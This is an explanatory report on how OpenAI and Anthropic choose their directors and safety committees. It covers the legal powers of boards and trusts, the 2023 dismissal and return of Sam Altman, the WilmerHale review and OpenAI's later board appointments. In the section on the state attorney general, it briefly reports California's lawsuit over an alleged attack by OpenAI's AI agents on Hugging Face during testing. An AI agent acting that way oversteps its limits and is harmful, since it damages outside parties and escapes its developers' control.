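# How nonprofit and hybrid AI organisations choose their leaders and safety-committee members

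## Who appoints whom in a nonprofit or hybrid AI organisation

Hybrid AI organisations are companies with investors in which a nonprofit or a trust holds power over the board, at least on paper. They include some of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is also a PBC. A trust whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic elects a majority of its directors. Much AI safety research also happens in ordinary charities, which have a board and a chief executive but no investors.

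In each of these organisations, a few people decide how much risk is acceptable. At the developers, this includes deciding whether an AI system is too dangerous to train or release. Choosing these people is hard because most of the events they must judge have never happened. Nobody has a record of averting a catastrophe caused by AI, or of correctly dismissing a false alarm about one. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, quotes current and former employees on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Committee members have to decide how much weight to give such warnings, and whoever appoints them has to guess, earlier and with less information, whether they will judge correctly.

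### The offices and what each can do

Most of the other offices get their power from the board. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, which applies to both companies, the board manages a corporation's business or directs the people who do, and a majority of the directors present at a meeting normally decides a question. A single director therefore has little power beyond one vote.

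The board usually picks the chief executive. As Anthropic explained when it announced its trust in 2023, the chief executive and the rest of the leadership team then hire and manage the employees. Most decisions about risk never reach a board meeting, so the chief executive and the staff below, including the head of any safety team, make them. The head of a safety team may understand the models far better than any director, but has only the authority that the chief executive delegates and can take back.

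At a Delaware corporation, a safety committee that exercises the board's powers consists of directors and has only the powers that the board or the bylaws give it. Whoever chooses the directors therefore determines who is eligible for the committee. The law also protects directors and committee members who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. This is sensible for part-time members, but it also means that they can approve something dangerous because of a mistaken report and not be legally liable.

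Anthropic's trustees are entirely outside the company. They elect and remove directors and receive advance notice of certain major actions. They do not approve models themselves, but they choose the people who do.

Some of these bodies decide and others only advise, and their titles don't reliably show which. A body decides if its objection stops a release that the chief executive wants to go ahead with. On paper, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, has this power. OpenAI also has a Safety Advisory Group. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, company policy assigns this group the job of determining whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards suffice. Its findings influence the release decision, but other people make that decision. Non-voting observers have even less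 power, though they attend board meetings and may speak there.

A body may also have the power to decide but not use it. Robert Weissman, a critic of the restructuring, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control over OpenAI was "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The committee's chair has since testified that the committee twice formally requested a delay of a model. Not For Private Gain counts this in the committee's favour but notes that outsiders do not know when or why it made the requests. These two cases are enough to show that the power exists, but they are too few and too short on detail to show how the committee behaves when a delay is expensive.

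### Four ways to fill a seat

In many nonprofits, the sitting members of the board or trust choose their successors. Such a body is called self-perpetuating, and Anthropic's trust is one. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the trust as Anthropic's outside counsel, compare it to the board of a nonprofit hospital in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Removal is also mostly up to colleagues, who can decline to renew a member's term. This method keeps investors from buying seats, but a group with a shared blind spot will tend to pick successors who have it too, and no outside electorate can vote them out. Someone else must also choose the first members, and in Anthropic's case the company's board did.

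In an ordinary company the stockholders elect the directors, and holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove any of them, with or without cause. If the directors' terms are staggered over several years, the default is removal for cause only. Founders who hold enough votes have the same power. Investors can also bargain for a seat, and Anthropic created one in 2023 for those who bought shares in its third large funding round or later. Of the four routes, this one gives the strongest means of correction. But stockholders who lose money when a release is delayed have more reason to remove a director who delayed it than one who approved it too readily.

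Hybrid organisations get round this with a special class of stock. Delaware law allows a company's charter to give the holders of one class the right to elect particular directors, and then only that class can remove those directors without cause. Anthropic's trust holds Class T stock. The OpenAI Foundation holds Class N stock, which gives its board the sole power to appoint the directors of OpenAI Group PBC. The board can also remove them, but the agreements with the two states that reviewed the restructuring do not describe that power as "sole". An investor may own a large share of either company and still be unable to pick these directors.

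The OpenAI Foundation's board can remove the company's directors, but how much of a check this provides depends on who sits on the foundation's board. In the autumn of 2026 it had 11 members, nine of whom also sat on the company's board, according to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card*.

A regulator can shape a board without choosing anyone. The clearest example is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed so that the state would not object to its restructuring. OpenAI agreed that:

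- the chair of the safety committee would sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's, with Zico Kolter as chair at the outset
- at least one more director would serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year
- most of the company's directors would be independent, that is, with no job at the company and no tie that could compromise their judgement.

The company's board determines who meets that last test. The Foundation satisfied the one-year condition by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. All of these conditions concern a person's positions and outside ties. The memorandum doesn't require members to know about AI risk or to have a record of judging it well, and the only training it provides for is in directors' legal duties. The attorney general did not gain a right to dismiss anyone. Disputes between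 the parties over the terms go to court in San Francisco.

### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors of a nonprofit have two main duties, which the Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiduciary Duties of a Director* sets out for California. The duty of care roughly requires them to pay attention and inform themselves, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the organisation's interests ahead of their own. According to OpenAI's memorandum, the Foundation's directors must also act in support of its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

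A board remains responsible for work it delegates to a committee or an executive. The law firm Adler & Colvin's *What Every Nonprofit Board Member Should Know* illustrates this with the Sibley hospital case, in which the board left the hospital's investments to the treasurer and did not check on him. The court held that every director had breached the duty to supervise. A board that left safety entirely to its safety committee would run a similar risk.

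PBC directors have more discretion. The Delaware Code's *§ 365. Duties of directors* (2024) requires them to balance the three sets of interests, but they owe no duty to the people affected by the company or to the beneficiaries of its public purpose. They satisfy their duties to the company and its stockholders if a balancing decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

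In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery confirmed that this is a low bar, when it ruled for the first time on the duties of PBC directors. The dispute was over a financing that would raise two existing investors' stake from about 25 per cent to nearly 85. The court dismissed the stockholders' claims. According to Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, it read the final condition as excluding only corporate waste. The case was about money, and a dispute over a dangerous model might go differently. Still, the statute protects any balancing decision, and the test is whether the directors were informed and free of conflicts. Directors who read the reports, had nothing to gain and badly underestimated a danger would probably be protected.

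OpenAI is a partial exception. On safety and security, the directors of its company may consider only the mission, not stockholders' profits. Because this leaves them nothing to balance, the protection for balancing decisions may not cover them on these issues. The July ruling did not address this.

### The state attorney general

A charity has no owners who can sue when its directors fail in their duties, so a state official acts on the public's behalf. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The California Code's *Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act* (2024) gives that state's attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting the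 assets of "public benefit corporations". In the act, that term means a kind of nonprofit, not a for-profit company like Anthropic.

With OpenAI, California's attorney general has turned this general role into specific rights. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or gives up its right to appoint the company's directors. It must also pay for outside experts to help the state review such a step, and members of one of its board committees must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year. For Anthropic's trust, Morley and colleagues list the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough as enforcers, and mention no public official.

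An attorney general can also sue, but a suit is an imprecise way to correct an appointment. In November 2026, California sued both the Foundation and the PBC over an attack that OpenAI's AI agents carried out on the company Hugging Face during testing. The suit rests on unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, which would also apply to a company with no nonprofit above it. The attorney general wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Even if the state won everything it seeks, the members of both boards would stay the same. The allegations remain unproven, and OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI developer has.

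Private plaintiffs have been less successful. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early donor, asked a federal court to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. The jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case (Los Angeles Times, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*, 2026). The verdict did not address whether either man should hold his post.

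### Four questions, and the evidence that could answer them

Appointments at such different organisations can be compared by asking the same questions about each: who chose the person, by what stated criteria, on what evidence, and how the choice can be corrected.

"Who chose" covers the people with the vote and anyone they had to consult. Criteria matter because if the choosers never state what they are looking for, nobody can later show that they failed to find it. Some stated criteria are too vague to help much. Anthropic wanted its first trustees to show "thoughtfulness" and "strong character", and it would be hard to show from a candidate's written record that they lacked either. Correction includes dismissing someone or refusing them another term. It depends on somebody finding out that the person judged badly, which is far from certain when the committee's work is confidential.

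The question about evidence is the hardest. An appointer has roughly five kinds to draw on:

- The candidate's own account. It is easy to get, but candidates generally know which answer the listener hopes for. When a lawyer in the Musk trial asked Altman whether he was honest, he said "I believe so" and then amended it to yes, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. Neither version helps much.
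- References. The candidate normally picks the referees, and a referee who has doubts has little to gain by writing them down.
- Colleagues' testimony and documents. These come from people who watched the candidate work. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described Altman as telling one person one thing and the next person the opposite. But colleagues can have grievances or interests of their own, and the most candid material tends to surface in a lawsuit, years after anyone could have used it to make the appointment.
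- Past decisions under pressure. This is probably the closest thing to a real test, and luck muddies it. Someone who blocked a release cannot show what would have happened otherwise, while someone who approved a reckless one may have got away with it.
- Forecasts. A published probability is hard to reinterpret afterwards. To check a forecaster's calibration, though (whether things given a 20 per cent chance happen about 20 per cent of the time), one needs many forecasts that have come due, and catastrophes do not supply them. Suppose one candidate puts the chance of an AI catastrophe next year at 2 per cent and another at 20. If the year passes quietly, the first had given that outcome 98 per cent and the second 80, so the evidence favours the first by a ratio of only about 1.2 to 1.

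## OpenAI's first board and its judgement of Sam Altman, 2015 to 2023

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit with a board that chose its own members. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive because they no longer believed what he told them. He returned five days later, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

Testimony in Musk's lawsuit has since revealed much of the board's reasoning. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, gave a sworn deposition in October 2025. In 2026 the jury in Oakland watched recorded testimony from Mira Murati and from two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. This testimony is better evidence than the anonymous briefings of 2023, although the witnesses had had years to settle on a version of events, and some still had money at stake.

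### Founders, donors and people they knew

Altman and Musk chaired the first board together. Musk was the main early donor and gave $38 million in the first years, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. By 2017 the founders wanted far more money and considered creating a for-profit subsidiary. One plan would have let Musk fill four of 12 board seats, with one seat each for Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Musk told the jury that he expected his majority stake to shrink quickly. Altman testified that Musk wanted control and wanted it to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The plan failed, and Musk left the board in 2018.

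Later directors also tended to join through donations or personal connections. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker with a programme on AI risk, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined the board. Toner, an AI policy researcher, joined in 2021, the year Karnofsky left. She had worked at Open Philanthropy as a senior research analyst, according to her biography at Clearer Thinking. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, was an early donor. Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink, has children with Musk (Wang, 2026). Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora and moved in the same Silicon Valley circles as Altman. McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, joined in November 2018 and later told the court that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI at the time (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Will Hurd, a former congressman, joined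 in 2021.

On paper the board was a reasonable mix of people, but there is no public evidence that anyone compared candidates on their past judgement of risk or asked whether they could supervise a forceful chief executive. Sutskever later called the board inexperienced "in board matters".

Recruiting through funders also gave directors ties that others could later use against them. At Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer questioned him about a chain of connections from Toner to Open Philanthropy, to Karnofsky, and to Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. These connections don't show that Toner acted for a competitor, but they made it easy for a lawyer to cast doubt on her independence.

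### Three departures and a deadlock

At the start of 2023 the board had nine members. Hoffman and Zilis left in March, and Hurd left in the summer to run for president. That left Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, who worked at OpenAI, and D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, who did not.

The six directors considered new members, including candidates with expertise in AI safety, but could not agree on any of them. In November 2023 the programmer Simon Willison, an outside observer, blamed the whole crisis on "long-running board dysfunction". He thought the directors had fought for years, but that little depended on their fights until ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The deadlock probably made agreement even harder, because one new vote on a board of six could decide any dispute about Altman, which gave each side more reason to block the other's candidate.

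The three departures, which shrank the board from nine members to six, also made the dismissal possible. A majority now took four votes instead of five, so the three outside directors needed only one of the employee directors to join them. Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year but had not thought it feasible, and that he was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. The departures created that majority. He recalled that the three directors had left for different reasons, and nobody had chosen the remaining majority for its ability to judge a chief executive.

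### How the directors came to distrust Altman

Toner has given the fullest account of the outside directors' complaints, first in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). As PYMNTS summarised it, she said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman did not disclose his involvement with OpenAI's start-up fund, which he owned while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest. She also said that he gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions.

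The directors did not have to rely on other people's accounts of these incidents, because they knew what Altman had and had not told them. It is less clear how much the incidents prove. OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a modest research preview and did not foresee its success, so Altman's silence about it may have been careless. His defenders have said that he owned the fund only as a temporary arrangement, because that was the quickest way to set it up. That may be true, but it does not explain why the directors had to find out for themselves.

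The charge about safety processes is the most serious for a board whose job was to judge risk. Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom that Toner, in her deposition, compared making AI models to alchemy because no clear-cut test for safety exists. Toner also said the methods of OpenAI's internal safety board became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. When checks are this informal, part-time directors depend on the chief executive to tell them which ones took place. At least one check was missed when someone at Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, an episode that the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, regards as confirmed.

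The conflict became personal in October 2023, when Toner co-published a paper that portrayed Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. She said Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board, when they were already discussing his future (Fortune, 2024). Sutskever recalled thinking the article was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a sitting director. He discussed her possible departure with Altman and at one point supported it, but within weeks he voted with her to remove Altman.

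That same month, two executives told the board that they could not trust Altman, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'* (Zeff, 2024). Toner testified in 2026 that the decision began when Sutskever confided his own concerns. She said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026).

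The directors had concluded that they could not rely on Altman to tell them if a model was too dangerous. They were not ruling on a particular model. A rumour at the time held that they had panicked over a research breakthrough called Q*, but Toner called this "totally false", according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*.

### The memo and its sources

After some conversations with Sutskever, the three outside directors asked him for supporting screenshots. He thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo. He sent them a 52-page memo, which he opened by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He also sent a similar memo about Brockman. He testified that he had considered "termination" the appropriate action.

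According to the deposition, Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but he wrote the memo because the directors asked for it, and most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, then the chief technology officer. Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* overstated this when it described the memo as the result of a year spent gathering evidence.

OpenAI's lawyer went through the memo item by item and asked how he knew each thing. His answers varied a good deal.

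| Claim in the memo | How Sutskever knew | What he checked |
|---|---|---|
| Altman told Sutskever and a colleague, Jakub, conflicting things about how the company would be run | He heard one of the two versions himself | He was a direct witness to his half |
| Altman lied to Murati about the view that Jason Kwon, a senior executive, took of a safety review for GPT-4 Turbo | Murati told him and supplied screenshots | He did not ask Kwon, and did not know whether the model had gone through the review |
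| Altman retaliated subtly after Murati gave him feedback | Murati supplied the material | He did not ask Diane Yoon, who had attended some of the meetings |
| Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman used to run, pushed him out for similar behaviour | Murati repeated what another executive, Brad Lightcap, had told her | He did not ask Lightcap |
| The payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati told him | He did not ask Brockman |

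Sutskever had not spoken to the people named in the memo. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He had fully believed Murati. By 2025 he thought second-hand knowledge was "an invitation for further investigation", and the memo should have led to one.

The memo named people the directors might want to interview. Sutskever did not know whether they had followed up, and he recalled no discussion with them about doing so. The directors may have made checks he never heard about, and Toner's own complaints did not depend on the memo.

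The number of accusers is also weaker evidence against Altman than it seems. The two executives who approached the board were probably Sutskever and Murati, and if so, their warnings and the memo are a single body of evidence. For several of the episodes, the case depended on one person's honesty and memory.

The directors skipped some checks to keep their discussions secret. Sutskever withheld the memo from Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear", and he used a disappearing email because he feared a leak. Every interview with Kwon or Lightcap would have increased the chance that Altman found out. The directors' distrust of Altman made it harder for them to check whether that distrust was justified. They could have hired outside lawyers to question a few witnesses in confidence, though that also carried some risk of exposure.

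In recorded testimony that the court heard in May 2026, Murati said that Altman was "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). This turned part of the memo's hearsay into sworn, first-hand evidence, but two and a half years too late for the directors to use. It did not corroborate the stories about Y Combinator and Stripe, which she had only passed on.

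Sutskever's interests complicate his testimony. He still holds a financial interest in OpenAI, which has grown since he left, and he believed that the company was probably paying his lawyers. His statement that he had considered Altman a liar is perhaps more credible because, unlike his admissions about hearsay, it does not help OpenAI's side of the case.

### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November the board announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. The directors also took Brockman off the board and made Murati interim chief executive. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* quoted the board's wording and asked what it meant.

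In a call after the dismissal, the board pressed Altman to admit a pattern of deception. People on the call remember him saying "I can't change my personality", according to Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker, in a passage quoted by thezvi. Altman says he does not recall the remark, but he does not deny it. It could be a confession, or something he said out of exhaustion soon after losing his job.

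Altman then set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house in San Francisco. He has said that he told people there to relax and accept whatever happened, but also that his phone records show more than 12 hours of calls a day. When he asked Murati, who now held his job, whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she texted back "Sam this is very bad", according to trial exhibits reported by Newsday.

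Meanwhile, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever remembered Toner replying that it would be consistent. Her answer makes sense for a nonprofit whose stated beneficiary is humanity, and Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which it would be right, though he did not think these were such circumstances. It was also a poor way to win over people whose jobs were at stake. Robison (2023) reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced after the Sam* that Toner was under pressure too, and later accused a company lawyer of trying to intimidate her.

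According to Sutskever, the directors also spoke to Anthropic that weekend about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed it and remembered the other directors as more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended almost immediately because of practical obstacles. If he remembers correctly, the directors were considering handing OpenAI to the competitor Toner had praised in a paper a month earlier, which would have strengthened the suspicion that her judgement was partisan.

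Late on Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. By Monday 20 November, according to the episode notes for Decoder's *Chaos at OpenAI* (2023), Microsoft had said it would hire Altman, and hundreds of employees were threatening to follow him. Eventually 745 of 770 employees, about 97 per cent, signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board stepped down and reinstated Altman, according to the blogger digidai (2026) in *OpenAI 2024-2025*. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

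On Wednesday 22 November Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors.

### Why the power to dismiss was not enough

OpenAI's board had the votes to remove Altman and did so, but its power to dismiss covered only his position. Nobody needed a court to overrule the board, because most of OpenAI's value lay in its researchers, who could resign, and in money and computing power from Microsoft, which had put in about $11 billion by Willison's count. Within three days, the directors risked losing almost all the company's staff.

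The employees' threat to resign was credible because Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly offered to hire everyone who left. They could resign together and continue similar work at Microsoft.

The employees' letter is weak evidence about Altman's honesty. Employees who doubted him still had to guess what their colleagues would do. If most left, those who stayed would have jobs at an empty company, probably with worthless equity. Signing was less risky, and became safer with each new name. Sutskever signed even though he had written a memo accusing Altman of lying and had voted to dismiss him, so signing did not require believing that Altman had been candid.

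The directors might have persuaded some employees by explaining their decision. But they had just put Murati in charge, and they could not easily quote the memo without exposing her as the main source of its screenshots. They could have foreseen this problem, and before relying on her material they needed to find out whether she would stand behind it in public and decide what to say if she refused.

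The directors also misjudged the staff. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". He had worked with them for years, yet he was badly wrong. While the outcome was still open, traders on the prediction market Manifold, who had the advantage of seeing the first reactions, put the chance of Altman's return at about 50 per cent. Even without that information, a board about to dismiss a popular founder had reason to treat a revolt as one of the main possibilities and to talk to Microsoft beforehand.

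### Two readings of the decision

One reading is that the directors judged Altman correctly but prepared badly for his removal. A board can replace a chief executive without proof of wrongdoing, because it employs him and relies on him for most of what it knows. Toner pointed to this dependence in 2024, when she said that all four directors had stopped believing what Altman told them and that this made their position "completely unworkable". On this view, the lack of a single damning incident matters little, because directors who must check everything the chief executive says cannot supervise a company developing technology it considers dangerous.

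Other people who had worked with Altman described similar behaviour. Farrow and Marantz, drawing partly on notes, report that before 2020 Altman told Dario and Daniela Amodei that a senior executive had accused them of plotting a coup. Daniela Amodei fetched the executive, who denied it. According to a person briefed on the exchange, Altman then denied having made the claim. Altman says this is not quite how he remembers it, and that he accused them only of "political behavior". The Amodeis now run a competitor, so they are not neutral witnesses, but the similar complaints in a dispute years earlier give the directors' account some support.

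The directors' haste is also easier to defend than it first appears. Toner said Altman was trying to remove her from the board. If he had succeeded, the other three could still have outvoted him and Brockman three to two. But adding one director friendly to Altman would have produced a tie, which would have left him in place.

The opposing reading is that the evidence did not justify dismissal. Much of the memo was hearsay, and Murati was its main source. Sutskever had not spoken to the witnesses it named and, as far as he knew, neither had the other directors. Some of the complaints concern ordinary management failings. For example, Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Dario Amodei's conditions for running research, which is indecision but not necessarily dishonesty. A law firm later concluded that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal, a finding that Toner and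 McCauley dispute.

Altman has partly answered the charge of inconsistency. He told The New Yorker that some people want a leader who is certain and never changes course, but that in AI "things change extremely quickly", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. This could explain why he warned about releasing GPT-2 in 2019 and later gave the public far more capable models, but it does not answer Murati's complaint that he told different people opposite things.

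His supporters have a stronger case over Y Combinator. Paul Graham, its co-founder, has denied that it fired Altman. He says he asked Altman to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI, and Altman chose OpenAI. Graham is on good terms with Altman, so he has a reason to describe the departure favourably. But he knew about it first-hand, while the memo's version had passed through at least two people before it reached Sutskever.

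Two weeks into the trial, nobody had produced a decisive document, and the judge said the case would depend on whom the jurors believed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). The jury went on to find that Musk had sued too late, so it never had to decide whether Altman had misled his board.

On the evidence now public, the directors had good reason to distrust Altman from their own experience, and Murati's sworn testimony has since strengthened the case. But they had much weaker grounds for acting before anyone had questioned the main witnesses. A short, confidential inquiry might have eliminated the claims that were poorly supported and left the directors with a case they could defend in public. It might also have leaked, and Altman could well have then kept his job without a vote.

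### Toner's later argument

Asked on The Verge's podcast Decoder in November 2026 whether she would vote the same way again, Toner answered "of course" and added that the directors had known it would be painful, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). But she declined to make Altman's character the main issue. She said things are in a bad way if hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy. She favours different structures and involving more people with more perspectives.

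In his deposition, Sutskever said he expected that whoever ends up in charge of artificial general intelligence will, with few exceptions, be someone skilled at holding power. He said that picking that person will be like "choosing between different politicians", and that a saint would find it very hard to get the job.

If they are right, finding a more honest chief executive would help less than it seems, and somebody has to be able to overrule whoever holds the post. OpenAI's six-member board had that power in 2023. Four members used it, and they lost to employees and an investor who had no vote on the board. Adding directors would not have changed that unless one of them could have won over the staff or Microsoft. A regulator's authority, unlike the board's, does not depend on whether employees agree to stay. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024) reported that Toner and McCauley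 drew a similar lesson in The Economist in May 2024, arguing that OpenAI's "experiment in self-governance" was not enough without regulation.

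## How OpenAI reviewed its chief executive and replaced its directors

After Altman returned in November 2023, OpenAI had a board of three. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary and president of Harvard, also joined, and Adam D'Angelo stayed on from the previous board. They had to find out whether the previous board had been right about Altman and recruit new directors to supervise him.

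### WilmerHale's review

Taylor and Summers oversaw the review. D'Angelo, who had voted for the dismissal and was an obvious witness, did not sit on their committee. The two men interviewed several law firms and chose Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale, according to messages Altman and Taylor posted on OpenAI's website.

On 8 December 2023, WilmerHale began reviewing the events around the dismissal, including the management and governance problems that people had raised with the old board. It could also add issues it found itself. In three months, its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews with former directors, executives, the old board's advisers and others. As far as anyone knows, the old board had carried out no comparable review.

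OpenAI announced the outcome of WilmerHale's review in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down. It found that the directors had acted hastily, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns, and had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company. It also found that they had acted within their discretion and that their public statement about Altman's lack of candour had accurately described their reasons. The main published conclusion about Altman is that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

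The committee then recommended that the full board endorse the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman. The board at that point apparently consisted of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, so the committee's two members held a majority.

### What the summary can establish

OpenAI did not publish the report (OODAloop, 2024). Outsiders have only a summary of a few hundred words and Taylor's remarks on a call with reporters. These are decent evidence that a large inquiry took place, but much weaker evidence that Altman was fit for the job.

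Very little that a chief executive does would oblige a board to dismiss him. The finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" could therefore be true whether he had repeatedly misled the directors about small things or had never misled them. The finding about the old board's statement is also ambiguous. It may mean that Altman had not been candid, but read literally, it means only that the directors gave their true reasons, and they could still have been wrong about him.

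WilmerHale also found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. This is consistent with Toner's complaint about safety processes, which was about what Altman told the board, not a particular product.

The committee had an interest in the result as well. Taylor and Summers got their seats in the settlement that brought Altman back, and he thanked them both in his message to staff for putting their lives on hold to help. If they had found him unfit, they would have had to dismiss him again, and nearly all the employees had threatened to leave the first time. None of this shows that they put pressure on the lawyers, and WilmerHale had its own reputation to protect. But the board would probably have declared its confidence in Altman whether the report criticised him mildly or fairly seriously, so outsiders can learn little from the declaration about how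 critical the report was.

OpenAI gave almost no positive reasons for keeping Altman. Taylor said the board had unanimously concluded that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders, and the committee expressed "full confidence" in them. The summary's best argument is that trust had failed between Altman and particular directors, most of whom had now gone. This argument is less convincing because Murati, an executive, had also complained, and because the summary mentions "internal management challenges" that the old board had hoped to ease, without explaining what they were.

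OpenAI could have published a list of the main allegations without exposing witnesses, and said whether WilmerHale found each one true, false or impossible to settle. Its lawyers may have feared that this would help people suing the company. Without such a list, almost nobody could learn from the review except the three directors who had access to its findings.

The board also announced new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, additional committees and an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The hotline addresses a problem from 2023, when executives had complained to individual directors in secret. How useful it is depends on who reads the reports and whether they are willing to question the chief executive, and OpenAI explained neither.

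### From three directors to eleven

In November 2023 Taylor promised a board whose experience would range "from technology to safety to policy". Since then 11 people from outside the company have joined it, including Taylor and Summers.

| Joined | Director and background | What OpenAI said it wanted | Main skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bret Taylor, software executive | Only the general promise above | Large-company management |
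| November 2023 | Larry Summers, economist and former Treasury secretary | Only the general promise above | Finance and economic policy |
| March 2024 | Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation | Experience of leading global organisations and handling complex regulation | Management of a large organisation |
| March 2024 | Nicole Seligman, former general counsel of Sony | The same | Law |
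| March 2024 | Fidji Simo, then head of the grocery-delivery company Instacart | The same | Large-company management |
| June 2024 | Paul Nakasone, retired general and former head of the National Security Agency | A member for its safety committee | Security |
| 2024 | Zico Kolter, computer scientist | See the next section | Safety research |
| January 2025 | Adebayo Ogunlesi, head of the investment fund Global Infrastructure Partners | Success in global organisations and complex commercial settings | Finance |
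| July 2026 | David Vélez, founder and head of Nubank | Leadership of global institutions, use of technology to widen access | Finance and large-company management |
| July 2026 | Robin Vince, head of BNY | The same | Finance and large-company management |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | Technical judgement, readiness to challenge prevailing assumptions | Safety research |

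Altman rejoined in March 2024, and Summers and Simo have since left. With D'Angelo, that makes the present 11.

OpenAI seems to have chosen directors according to what it needed most at the time. After the crisis, it recruited people who knew how boards work. Peters reported in *Former head of NSA joins OpenAI board* that Nakasone joined a safety committee that Altman led at the time. Ogunlesi arrived while OpenAI was considering a change from nonprofit to for-profit status, according to The Verge's *OpenAI adds BlackRock executive to its board*. Only two of the 11 have safety research as their main skill.

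Neither Kolter nor Christiano can vote on the board of the company that builds the models. The agreement with California requires Kolter to stay off that board, and Christiano attends only as a non-voting observer, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Both vote on the nonprofit's board and its safety committee. This arrangement keeps them free of duties to stockholders, but it leaves no safety researcher among the company's nine voting directors. OpenAI's *Our structure* had said that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the nonprofit's board. The Foundation brought in a new person instead, so no existing director gave up a vote at the company.

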